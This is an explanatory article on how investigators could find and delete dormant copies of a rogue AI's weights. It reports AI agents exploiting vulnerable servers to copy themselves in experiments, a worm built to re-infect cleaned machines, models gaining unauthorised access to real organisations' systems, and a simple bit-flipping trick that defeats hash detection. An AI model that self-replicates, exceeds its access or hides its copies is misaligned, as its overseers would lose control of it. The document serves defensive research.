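# Finding and Deleting Dormant Copies of a Rogue AI's Weights

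## What is a dormant weight copy, and why must a cleanup look for it?

A dormant copy is a stored set of an AI model's weights that no machine is currently running. Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and with the right software and hardware they are enough to run it. Dormant copies become a problem when the model belongs to a rogue AI, an AI system that runs and acts without the permission of anyone entitled to control it. An agent is a running instance of the model, with the software that lets it act. Investigators may stop every active agent and still miss a file from which a person or a program can start the system again. A cleanup is the whole effort to stop a rogue AI's active agents and remove what they left behind, and it ends only with eradication, the state in which no usable copy remains anywhere. No organisation has publicly reported completing such a cleanup.

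### What a weight file needs in order to run

A weight file contains very large tables of numbers, with labels that show where each table belongs in the network. It does nothing by itself. To run the model, inference software has to read the tables and do the arithmetic. The machine needs enough memory to hold the tables and processors, usually graphics processors (GPUs), fast enough to do billions of multiplications for each word. A person, a scheduled task, a start-up script or another AI agent also has to launch the software. To take actions as well as answer, the model needs a harness, a program that passes its output to tools such as a command line and returns the results.

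A model can be loaded on modest equipment. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, loaded a model with 1 billion parameters (individual weights) onto a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory that was already running part of a house. The model was a 768 MB file, and loading it required a separate open-source program.

The size of a weight file in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used for each one, divided by eight. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 GB at 16 bits each, a common format for trained weights. Quantisation rounds the numbers to fit into fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model takes about 35 GB, with some loss of quality. Real files differ from the formula, which would give 500 MB for Saxton's model, because quantised files often keep some tables at higher precision. *Anthropic says small AI models could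 soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for the largest models. At 5 trillion, the weights would take about 10 TB at 16 bits and 2.5 TB at 4.

Storing a model is far easier than running it. A 140 GB file fits on the drive of an ordinary laptop whose memory could hold only a fraction of it, and a 2.5 TB file fits on one consumer hard disk. A search limited to machines with powerful GPUs would therefore miss most of the places a copy could be stored.

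### Three cases that need different cleanups

In the first case, the developer keeps the weights secret on its own servers and sells access to the model's answers, until a thief or the model itself copies the weights out. Every copy outside the developer's control descends from that leak, so deleting all of them would solve the problem. The developer also still has the original, which investigators can compare with suspicious files. A search for dormant copies is most useful in this case.

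The second case is a rogue AI built on an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Deleting a copy from a hacked server achieves little if the same file is on a public website. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out that a self-spreading AI could either carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub. A cleanup then has to concentrate on the active agents, their harness and the security holes that let them in. The weight files are useful mostly as evidence of where the agents have been. However, if someone has retrained a public model and never published the result, the retrained weights are as scarce as those of a secret model, so it makes sense to search for them.

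An agent of the third kind has no weights of its own, so searching disks for them would find nothing. It consists of text files, such as instructions and accumulated notes, which a small program sends to a commercial model over the internet. The LessWrong post *Personality Self-Replicators* distinguishes copying such an agent from stealing weights, which is hard partly because weight files are so large. The text files can be small enough to email. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic's researchers describe a similar "API-based replicator" that steals people's credentials to pay for its use of commercial models. The company that runs the model can cut off such an agent by revoking the credentials, at least until the agent finds others or switches to another provider.

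### Can models place copies on other machines?

Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of tests that divides AI self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new computers and staying there. As of 2025, the five leading models they tested succeeded at many of these components but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Experiments in 2026 made that finding out of date.

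*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests of the complete sequence that Air, Volkov and colleagues ran for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Each standard run used two isolated environments on a GPU server. One held the agent and a set of weights, and the other held a deliberately vulnerable web application. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second environment and install a working copy of the model and harness there. The researchers counted a success only when the new copy answered a query. They varied the prompt's wording, the vulnerability and the set-up across more than 1,000 runs.

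The table shows results for the first target, excluding runs where the model refused the task. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Claude is Anthropic's model.

| Model acting as agent | Runs | Weights reached the target | New copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
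| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached a 33% success rate, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded. Some models often refused, and the largest Qwen model declined 77 of 124 times. Models improved quickly, with nine months between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

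For a cleanup, the gap between the last two columns matters more than the success rates. Weights arrived on the target in 115 of the runs in the table, but 49 of those runs produced no working copy. Sometimes the agent never launched the model, and sometimes it launched the inference software but got no answer. Opus 4.5 accounted for 26 of the 49. Dormant copies can therefore come from failed attempts at replication as well as from an AI that plans ahead and hides a reserve. Investigators who count only the replicas that once ran will undercount the files.

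Palisade also ran a chain outside the laboratory containers, on rented machines in four countries. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

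These were easy targets. Each had one easy vulnerability and none of the defences a company would normally run, and the agents received the address of the machine to attack. A target also needed suitable GPUs and room for the weights, about 119 GB for the largest Qwen model. Air and colleagues expect that finding such machines on the open internet would be the main obstacle. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. The experiment therefore measured how well an agent can move a weight file it already has. It did not test how a model whose weights are secret would get them out of its developer's servers.

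A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one that used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each target. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. On average it gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and none ran active defences, so these rates are weak evidence of how the worm would do against a well-defended company.

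Guan and colleagues' worm copied the model only to machines with a GPU. The other infected machines got just the agent software and sent their queries to a machine that had the model. An investigator who finds the worm on 20 machines may therefore find weights on only a few. All 20 still have to be cleaned, because the researchers designed surviving copies of the worm to take over one another's work and re-infect cleaned machines.

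Zhou and Freeman asked whether replication could work without such powerful hardware. In one test, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters set up inference on eight of nine types of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists small Nvidia boards, Apple computers, a gaming PC and a Google AI chip among the types tested. In another test, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, and Anthropic estimated that at that pace the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on new hardware. Although this is slow, the arrangement complicates a search because no single box held the whole model, so a scan for a complete weight file would have found none.

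A separate test examined spread between devices, using eight cloud machines that imitated Android hardware. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The test was heavily simplified, and the researchers had left the connection to each machine open without a password. GLM-5.2, at 744 billion parameters and over 1 TB, was far too big for the targets, so it ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed", as Nolan reports, and objected that the agents had explicit orders to spread. The criticism is fair when applied to the headline claim, because nobody has yet shown a small model copying itself from one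 cheap device to the next unaided. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

The agents in all three projects were following instructions, so the results concern ability and don't show whether a model would try this unprompted. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025. This distinction matters less for a search, because a file that a human thief put on a server is as easy to restart as one that an agent put there.

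### Has it happened outside a test?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a model copied its own weights to a machine outside a test. The latest explicit statement from a developer is from October 2026, when Anthropic's researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*). But models have reached real systems by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and notes OpenAI's disclosure, nine days earlier, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Breaking into a computer does not by itself put weights on it, but it was the step that models performed most reliably in the replication experiments.

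The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence against dormant copies than against active agents. Air and colleagues list the signs of a replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new inference processes, and network scanning. A dormant copy produces none of these once the transfer is over, though it still takes up disk space and anyone who looks can inspect its contents.

### The order of work in a cleanup

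A cleanup has to stop the active agents first, or at least alongside the other work, because a search for files makes little progress while new ones keep appearing. In Palisade's tests, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent that is still running can replace a deleted file within an hour. People disagree about whether anyone could stop a determined rogue AI at all.

Investigators then have to identify the model, because they cannot search for a file without knowing what counts as a match. For a secret model, the developer can supply the original. Otherwise, they must work from a possibly incomplete or altered copy recovered from an infected machine.

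Once the searchers have that reference, they can begin searching in sweeps. Each sweep covers every place they can reach, so it misses places they can't, such as a private drive in a drawer or a server in an uncooperative country. When a sweep finds a copy, whoever holds it must purge it, which means deleting it and all its backups and snapshots so that nobody can recover it.

Searchers keep watching after deleting the last file they found, because they cannot know that no others remain. Restarting a missed copy costs very little. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model, for example, ran on a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. If a new agent appears after all the known ones have stopped, it most likely came from a copy the searchers missed, and they have to start searching again from wherever that agent was running.

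## How does a scan recognise an unaltered weight file?

The simplest way to recognise a copy is to check whether its bytes match the original's. Searchers can do this by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's exact bytes, so they don't have to run the model or even hold the original. This finds any copy that someone has moved or renamed without changing its contents. If the contents have changed, the whole file's hash no longer matches, but hashing the file in pieces can still identify the parts that stayed the same.

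### Matching whole files

The developer first runs a hash function over each weight file. A common choice, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code. The developer sends the list of hashes to whoever holds the storage, such as a hosting provider (a company that rents out storage or computers). The provider hashes its stored files with the same function and checks whether each result is on the list. The developer can share the list without revealing the model because nobody can rebuild the weights from a hash.

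A matching SHA-256 hash is practically proof that two files are identical. SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. Comparing a million listed hashes with a quadrillion stored files takes 10<sup>21</sup> comparisons, so the expected number of accidental matches is about 10<sup>-56</sup>. Nobody has published a practical way to build a different file with the same hash.

A hash cannot match a file to a slightly altered copy, because changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *TensorDex* that one changed byte hides everything a file still shares with its earlier version. Someone may make such a change without trying to disguise the file. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public website for AI models, gives the example in *From Files to Chunks* of a user who edits one line of descriptive text in a multi-gigabyte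 file.

Many copies stay unaltered. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, examined 5.69 million files in Hugging Face's model repositories. They found that 1.18 million, about one in five, were exact duplicates, often because users had uploaded a model again without changing it. Those users had no reason to disguise anything, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a thief would leave the weights unaltered.

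Developers also tend to split a large model across several files. The largest file in Wang and colleagues' sample was 5.12 GB. At that size, a 140 GB model takes 28 files, each with its own hash. If someone alters one file, the other 27 still match.

### Matching parts of a file

A scan can apply the same test to smaller pieces of the model, such as tensors, which are individual tables of numbers. Common weight formats record where each tensor begins and ends, so a program can hash each one separately. A tensor's hash stays the same if someone rewrites the file's labels or moves the tensor to another file, but changing one number in the tensor changes its hash.

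Fixed blocks are smaller and work on any kind of file. The program cuts the file into blocks of, say, 64 KB and hashes each one. Overwriting a byte changes only one block, but inserting a byte near the start shifts all the later data by one position and so changes every block that follows.

Content-defined chunking avoids this by choosing where to cut based on the file's contents. A program slides a small window along the file, computes a quick hash of the bytes inside it, and ends a chunk wherever the hash fits a set pattern. Past an insertion, the window covers the same bytes as before, so the program cuts in the same places and only the chunks near the edit change. Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* describes a storage system that works this way, with chunks of 8 to 128 KB and a target size of 64 KB.

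Xet deduplicates files, storing identical data only once to save space. It keeps a hash of every chunk and can match chunks across all users and repositories. A user's software normally queries only the first chunk of a file and roughly one in 1,024 of the others. Xet scrambles the reply so that the software can recognise only chunks it already has. A developer with the original weights could therefore, in principle, check whether pieces of them are already on Hugging Face, but an outsider could not use the service to list what is stored there.

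Splitting a 140 GB file into 64 KB chunks and hashing each one gives about 2.1 million hashes, which take up 68 MB. If someone edits the header (the descriptive section at the start of the file), all but a few chunks still match. If someone replaces one of a model's 80 equal-sized layers, about 27,000 chunks change and nearly 99% still match.

Retraining the whole model leaves almost no matching chunks. A 64 KB chunk holds 32,768 numbers of 16 bits each, and it matches only if every one of them is unchanged. Suppose retraining left 99.9% of the numbers unchanged, with the changes scattered at random. The chance that a given chunk survived would be 0.999<sup>32,768</sup>, or about 6 in a quadrillion, so probably none of the 2.1 million chunks would match. Real retraining sometimes leaves whole layers untouched, and the chunks in those layers would still match. Quantisation also leaves almost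 no matches, because it rewrites practically all of the data.

Wang and colleagues compared hashing at different levels on 1,742 models from five families. The last column gives their estimate of the index needed to cover 45 PB (45 million GB) of models.

| Piece hashed | Different hashes | Average size | Data found to be duplicate | Speed | Index for 45 PB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 5,683 | 3,717 MB | 3.8% | 6,503 MB/s | 0.77 GB |
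| Layer | 63,878 | 306 MB | 7.5% | 1,290 MB/s | 9 GB |
| Tensor | 452,109 | 41.6 MB | 11.1% | 1,350 MB/s | 61 GB |
| Content-defined chunk | 221,818,920 | 0.085 MB | 12.1% | 52 MB/s | 30,378 GB |

Tensor hashing found nearly as much duplicate data as chunk hashing, ran 26 times as fast and needed a far smaller index. It is the better choice for a new scan of files in a known format, while chunk hashes make sense where the storage system already has them. But even among models from the same few families, no method identified more than about an eighth of the data as duplicate, so exact matching is a poor way to find retrained relatives of a model.

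A partial match also needs more care than a whole-file match. If the rogue model started out as a public one, its untouched layers will match thousands of harmless files, so the searchers should first remove from their list any hash that also occurs in a public model. Anyone who expects a search can defeat all of these methods with a short program that changes the last bit of one number in every few kilobytes. This would barely affect the model's behaviour but would change every chunk and tensor hash.

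### Cheap checks before hashing

A scan can rule out most files without reading their contents. An unaltered copy has the same length as the original, and storage systems record the length of every file. If the searchers want only whole-file matches, they can skip every file whose length is not on the developer's list.

The scan next checks the file's header. Wang and colleagues found that two formats, safetensors and GGUF, accounted for over 90% of Hugging Face's model storage in 2025. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the header's length. The header must start with an opening brace, according to the software documentation site Docs.rs, and it lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how to fetch this list with two small requests, without downloading the weights. A GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF", followed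 by a version number, the number of tensors and similar details, according to a copy of the format's specification published by the Linux distribution Debian.

The list of tensor shapes describes the model's architecture. If the secret model has an unusual architecture, a file with the same shapes is worth examining even when no hash matches, because retraining and quantisation usually don't change the shapes. The searchers can then test that file with a fingerprint, a measurement that stays similar when someone modifies a model.

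Names and descriptions are less useful. Lan and colleagues analysed 2.75 million Hugging Face repositories in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% listed the model family and that users often copied or edited these details. Someone hiding a file can also rename its tensors, remove the header or put it in a compressed archive. Splitting a model into pieces, as Zhou and Freeman did across 15 TV boxes, defeats a check on file length, and encryption defeats both checks on the contents.

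### Checksums that storage companies already keep

Large storage services compute a checksum, a short code for detecting damaged data, when a customer uploads a file. If the developer computes the same kind of checksum for its weight files, a service can look for matches without rereading the stored data. Few services keep SHA-256 checksums by default, though.

*Checking object integrity in Amazon S3*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists CRC64NVME, a 64-bit checksum, as the S3 storage service's default and SHA-256 as an option. S3 computes CRC64NVME when the uploader supplies no checksum, and customers can choose from ten types, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms* (2026). A file may therefore have no CRC64NVME value to compare if its uploader chose another type.

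Google's storage service computes CRC32C, a 32-bit checksum, for every file it stores. Google Cloud's *Data validation and change detection with checksums* explains that some files also have a 128-bit MD5 hash, but files uploaded in parts do not. Large weight files are often uploaded this way.

Azure generates an MD5 hash when a customer uploads a file in a single operation, which can handle up to 5,000 MiB (about 5.2 GB) according to Microsoft's *Put Blob*. For larger files uploaded in blocks, Azure does not compute a hash of the whole file, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, so one exists only if the uploader supplied it. Oracle also uses MD5 by default, but computes it separately for each part of a large upload, so two identical files can have different checksums if their upload settings differed.

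These short checksums produce more false matches than SHA-256. CRC32C has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so each value on the developer's list would match about 230 unrelated files in a store of a trillion files. Requiring the same file length would remove nearly all of these matches. In the same store, CRC64NVME would give about one accidental match for every 20 million values on the list. Anyone can also construct a file with a chosen CRC, so the company should confirm a match with SHA-256 before it deletes a customer's data.

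The same bytes give the same CRC in every customer's account, because the calculation uses no secret key. The storage provider could therefore compare CRCs across customers. AWS, Google and Microsoft present them as a way for customers to check their own files, and the documents above describe no search across accounts. Of the systems covered here, only Hugging Face's Xet has a documented lookup across all users.

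### What it costs to read everything again

Looking up existing hashes requires very little computation. SHA-256 hashes for all 5.69 million files in the Hugging Face study would fit in 182 MB, while the files themselves took up 11.89 PB. Hashing all the files again would take one 48-core machine 21 days at the 6.5 GB per second that Wang and colleagues measured for whole-file hashing. Content-defined chunking, at 52 MB per second, would take about seven years.

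The work is easy to split among machines, but the amount of data is growing fast. Lan and colleagues put Hugging Face's total storage, including datasets, at over 76 PB at the end of 2025, and expected it to pass 1,000 PB by the end of 2026. Hashing 1,000 PB of files in full would take about 1,800 of these machines one day.

Reading the data where it is stored is much cheaper than downloading it. In a pricing example on AWS's *Amazon S3*, sending data out over the internet costs $0.09 per GB, while transfers to other AWS services in the same region are free. At that rate, downloading one 140 GB file costs $12.60, and downloading 11.89 PB would cost over $1 million.

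AWS has a tool that computes SHA-256 or other checksums for files a customer has already stored, announced in *Amazon S3 introduces a new way to verify the content of stored datasets* (2025). One job can cover billions of files without downloading any of them, according to AWS's *Compute checksums*. Jobs on archive storage can take up to a week, and the tool can't process files encrypted with customer-supplied keys. An answer on AWS re:Post, the company's help forum, gives the general price of batch jobs as $0.25 each plus $1 per million files. A billion files would therefore cost about $1,000, though checksum jobs may have further charges.

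A company that suspects a copy in its own account could run such a job itself. But file systems on ordinary servers record names and lengths and usually not hashes, so a scan there has to read every file that passes the quick checks.

### What the developer must have kept

A hash of the finished model matches only copies of that model. During training, developers also save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. Lan and colleagues note that large training projects often keep many of them. Each checkpoint has different weights and therefore different hashes. A thief could take any of them, so the developer needs hashes for every checkpoint, as well as for each version it converts to another format, splits differently or quantises for its own servers.

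The developer should compute several kinds of hash when it saves each file, because nobody can derive a CRC64NVME value or a set of chunk hashes from a SHA-256 hash later. The lists of hashes are small enough to keep indefinitely. For 1,000 checkpoints of 140 GB each, split into 28 files, the SHA-256 hashes take less than 1 MB and the chunk hashes about 68 GB. The developer also has to keep the lists where neither a thief nor the rogue AI could alter them.

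Versions that others make after the theft are harder to list in advance. The developer can run popular quantisation programs on its own weights and hash the results. But GGUF alone has more than 20 quantised number formats, and a different program version or setting can produce different bytes. If the developer deleted a checkpoint without hashing it, exact matching can find stolen copies only after investigators recover one and hash it.

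## How can a copy be recognised after its weights have been changed?

Exact hashes fail on a changed copy, but searchers can instead use a fingerprint of the model's weights or behaviour. In early 2025 Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, over 99% of the total. The best fingerprints have picked out every modified copy in tests on 150 to 210 pairs of models. But a real scan would cover millions of unrelated models, and at that scale even a very low error rate would produce many false alarms.

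### What ordinary changes do to the numbers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new material, such as medical questions. It changes the weights by small amounts and leaves some unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with three fine-tuned versions and found that the differences in weights clustered tightly around zero. Mistral models, which have almost the same architecture but a separate origin, differed far more from the Llama model. Continued pretraining also extends a model's training, but it can involve trillions of tokens and changes the weights more than fine-tuning does.

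Quantisation might round both 0.0137 and 0.0142 to 0.014, but a program can convert the rounded values back into numbers close to the originals.

Pruning makes a model smaller. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and keeps the tables the same shape. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers, so the shapes change, and developers usually retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. Merging combines several models, most simply by averaging the weights in matching positions.

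Reordering changes only the positions of the numbers. In a simple layer, a neuron is one column of numbers in one table and the matching row in the next. If someone moves both to the same new position, the model still gives the same answers. A layer has thousands of neurons, so there are an enormous number of equivalent ways to order them.

### Comparing the weights

Wang and colleagues use a cheap measure called bit distance. A program lines up the weights of two models with the same architecture and counts the bits that differ:

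D = (1/n) × Σ H(w<sub>i</sub>, ŵ<sub>i</sub>)

Two models can be compared by counting the bits that differ between each weight in one and the weight in the same position in the other, then averaging over all the weights. When researchers grouped 311 models this way, models in the same family typically differed by about 3.5 to 6 of the 16 bits in a weight, and models from different families by more than 6. A score close to 6 is therefore weak evidence either way. Reordering the weights also makes the comparison unreliable, because the program then compares weights that don't correspond.

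Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, looked for a quantity that reordering cannot change. They found it in attention, the part of a model that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention uses a query table, W<sub>Q</sub>, and a key table, W<sub>K</sub>. HuRef multiplies them together with X, a table whose rows are the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) of some chosen tokens:

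M = X W<sub>Q</sub> W<sub>K</sub><sup>T</sup> X<sup>T</sup>

The T means that rows and columns are swapped. Reordering the embedding dimensions turns X into XP, where P is a matrix that shuffles columns. The model then works only if W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> become P<sup>−1</sup>W<sub>Q</sub> and P<sup>−1</sup>W<sub>K</sub>. Each P in the product cancels with a P<sup>−1</sup>, so M stays the same. Shuffling the columns of W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> in the same way also leaves M unchanged.

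The example below has two tokens and two dimensions, and each pair of brackets encloses one row of a table. The right-hand column swaps the two embedding dimensions and also the two columns of W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub>.

| | Original | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) (1, 1) | (0, 1) (1, 1) |
| W<sub>Q</sub> | (1, 2) (3, 4) | (4, 3) (2, 1) |
| W<sub>K</sub> | (2, 0) (1, 1) | (1, 1) (0, 2) |
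| W<sub>Q</sub>W<sub>K</sub><sup>T</sup> | (2, 3) (6, 7) | (7, 6) (3, 2) |
| M | (2, 5) (8, 18) | (2, 5) (8, 18) |

Every number in W<sub>Q</sub> has changed, but M is identical. HuRef also builds two similar products from other tables in the layer, and it uses only the last two layers. It chooses rare tokens because later training changes their embeddings least. The size of M depends only on the number of tokens chosen, so the method can compare models of different widths.

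HuRef scores two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Ten models derived from Meta's LLaMA-7B scored between 0.914 and 0.9995 when compared with it. Four independently trained models scored at most 0.032.

### Comparing internal activations

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares two models by giving both the same 200 inputs and recording the activations at one layer, which are the numbers the layer produces while the model processes an input. It then scores how similar the two sets of activations are with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in one model with the pattern in the other.

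Let X hold the suspect model's activations and Y the original's, with one row for each of the m inputs. The program first computes K<sub>X</sub> = XX<sup>T</sup>, a table showing how similar each pair of inputs looks inside the suspect model, and K<sub>Y</sub> in the same way. It centres both tables with the matrix H = I − (1/m)**11**<sup>T</sup>, which subtracts the averages (I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones). It then calculates

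HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K<sub>X</sub> H K<sub>Y</sub> H) / (m − 1)<sup>2</sup>

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

where tr means the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 when the two centred tables are proportional, meaning that both models arrange the inputs in the same pattern. Reordering neurons does not affect the similarity between two inputs, so it does not affect the score. Both tables measure 200 by 200 however wide the layers are, which lets the method handle pruned models.

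In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models derived from Llama 2 7B, including a 4-bit copy, had an average similarity score of 0.96 with the original, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. A version fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens still scored 0.996, and versions with whole neurons and layers removed scored at least 0.93.

With this design, the developer of a secret model could give a hosting provider the 200-by-200 table of 40,000 numbers without sharing the weights. Comparing weights directly requires the developer to share part of the model or the provider to hand over its customers' files. Zeng and colleagues worried that even HuRef's products could leak information about a model, so they convert the products into an image and add a cryptographic proof that the developer computed the image honestly.

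REEF performed worse when other researchers tested it. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 34 public models, where it had to identify the parent of each of 22 suspects. It ranked the right parent first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. That is accurate enough to draw up a shortlist but not to justify deleting someone's file.

### Results on the same set of models

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines ideas from both approaches. It first takes the embeddings of the tokens that both models share and pairs each column in one model with its best match in the other, which reveals any reordering or sign change. It then applies the same reordering to the query and key tables and uses a version of CKA corrected for small samples to compare the two models' tables. Rotations and changes of scale do not affect CKA, so AWM does not have to work them out. The final score is the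 average over all layers.

The researchers tested 90 pairs of unrelated models and 60 pairs in which one model was derived from the other, with ten pairs for each of six kinds of change. The table shows how many of each ten each method recognised when its threshold allowed false matches on 1% of unrelated pairs. Upcycling means reusing a model's layers to build a larger model made of several "experts".

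| Change | AWM | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Continued pretraining | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Upcycling | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Adding images, video or sound | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Pruning | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| All 60 pairs | 60 | 52 | 18 |

AWM perfectly separated derived pairs of models from unrelated pairs. Unrelated pairs scored at most 1.5%, while the hardest derived pair, a 1-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 3 8B and its parent, scored 12 standard deviations above the unrelated average. Each comparison took under 30 seconds on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming GPU from 2020. The six changes tested did not include quantisation or merging, so this result does not cover them.

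REEF did poorly mostly because it gave unrelated models high similarity scores, which averaged 42% to 47% and exceeded 95% for some pairs. HuRef struggled with models that had been retrained for a very long time. It gave Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, a score barely distinguishable from an unrelated model's. HuRef's results also depend on the threshold chosen for a match. Zhang and colleagues treated its score of 0.23 for the model fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens as a failure, but in the AWM tests the same model scored eight standard deviations above the average for unrelated models.

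Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate how likely two models' weights are to match by chance. A model's weights start as random numbers, and training normally treats all the neurons in a layer alike. If two models started from separate random numbers, neuron 5 in one is no more similar to neuron 5 in the other than to neuron 900. In a fine-tuned copy, neuron 5 still resembles neuron 5 in the original. The test therefore pairs each neuron with the most similar neuron in the other model and measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. It converts the result into a p-value, the probability that independently trained models would agree at least that well, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

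Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which gave 69 related pairs and 141 independent ones. Every related pair had a p-value below 2.2 × 10<sup>−308</sup>, the smallest the software could represent. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B. To check for false matches, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting numbers, and the test correctly classified them as independent.

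Reordering the neurons defeats this version. A more robust version makes one pairing from each of two tables in the same layer and checks whether the pairings agree. In a copy, they should agree even if someone has shuffled the neurons. This version also separated all 210 pairs, and it works on models with different architectures, but its p-values have no mathematical guarantee.

Most of these experiments start from a finished model, but a thief might take a checkpoint from early in training. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, warn that recognising a model after fine-tuning is the easier problem and can give a false sense of safety. Their method uses slight preferences for certain output tokens, which come from the model's random starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes how a program averages each model's outputs over many inputs to find the tokens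 that model favours most, then tests whether the two models share those preferences. The preferences remain detectable throughout training, so the method could link an early checkpoint to the finished model even if the developer had deleted its own copy of that checkpoint.

### When investigators can only ask questions

Investigators may suspect that a stolen model is running behind someone else's website, where they can send it prompts but cannot open its files. Identifying a model from its responses to prompts mainly helps to connect an active agent with a known model, because a dormant copy produces no outputs.

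Zhu and colleagues found that comparing the probabilities two models give to the next token is an unreliable way to tell whether they are related. By that measure, CodeLlama, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two independently trained models were from each other. The text a model writes also contains identifying traces. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell apart the text of models trained on exactly the same data, even when only the random starting conditions differed. But later fine-tuning, or even a new system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), can disrupt fingerprints based on outputs, according to the AWM paper's review of earlier work.

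A developer can prepare for theft by planting a fingerprint in the model. *Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) describes a method called Chain & Hash, in which the developer trains the model to give particular responses to secret prompts. A cryptographic link between the prompts and responses lets the developer prove later that it chose them in advance. The method can't identify a model stolen before the developer planted the fingerprint.

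Other tests use traces that nobody planted. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026) show in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that a model's numerical outputs all lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, whose shape identifies the model. A developer that has kept its training data can use the tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). Models tend to memorise the most recent training data best, so these tests measure whether the suspect's outputs are linked to the order of the training data. They give exact p-values, but they need either a large amount of output or several retrained models for comparison.

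### False alarms in a large scan

Suppose a sweep covers 2 million stored models, about the scale of Hugging Face, which had over 1.5 million public models in 2025 according to Wang and colleagues. Suppose also that five of the 2 million are true copies and that the fingerprint wrongly matches 1 unrelated model in 10,000. The sweep would produce about 200 false alarms and at most 5 correct matches, so at most about 2.4% of the matches would be real. When the target is very rare, most matches are wrong even if the test is accurate, which is known as the base-rate problem.

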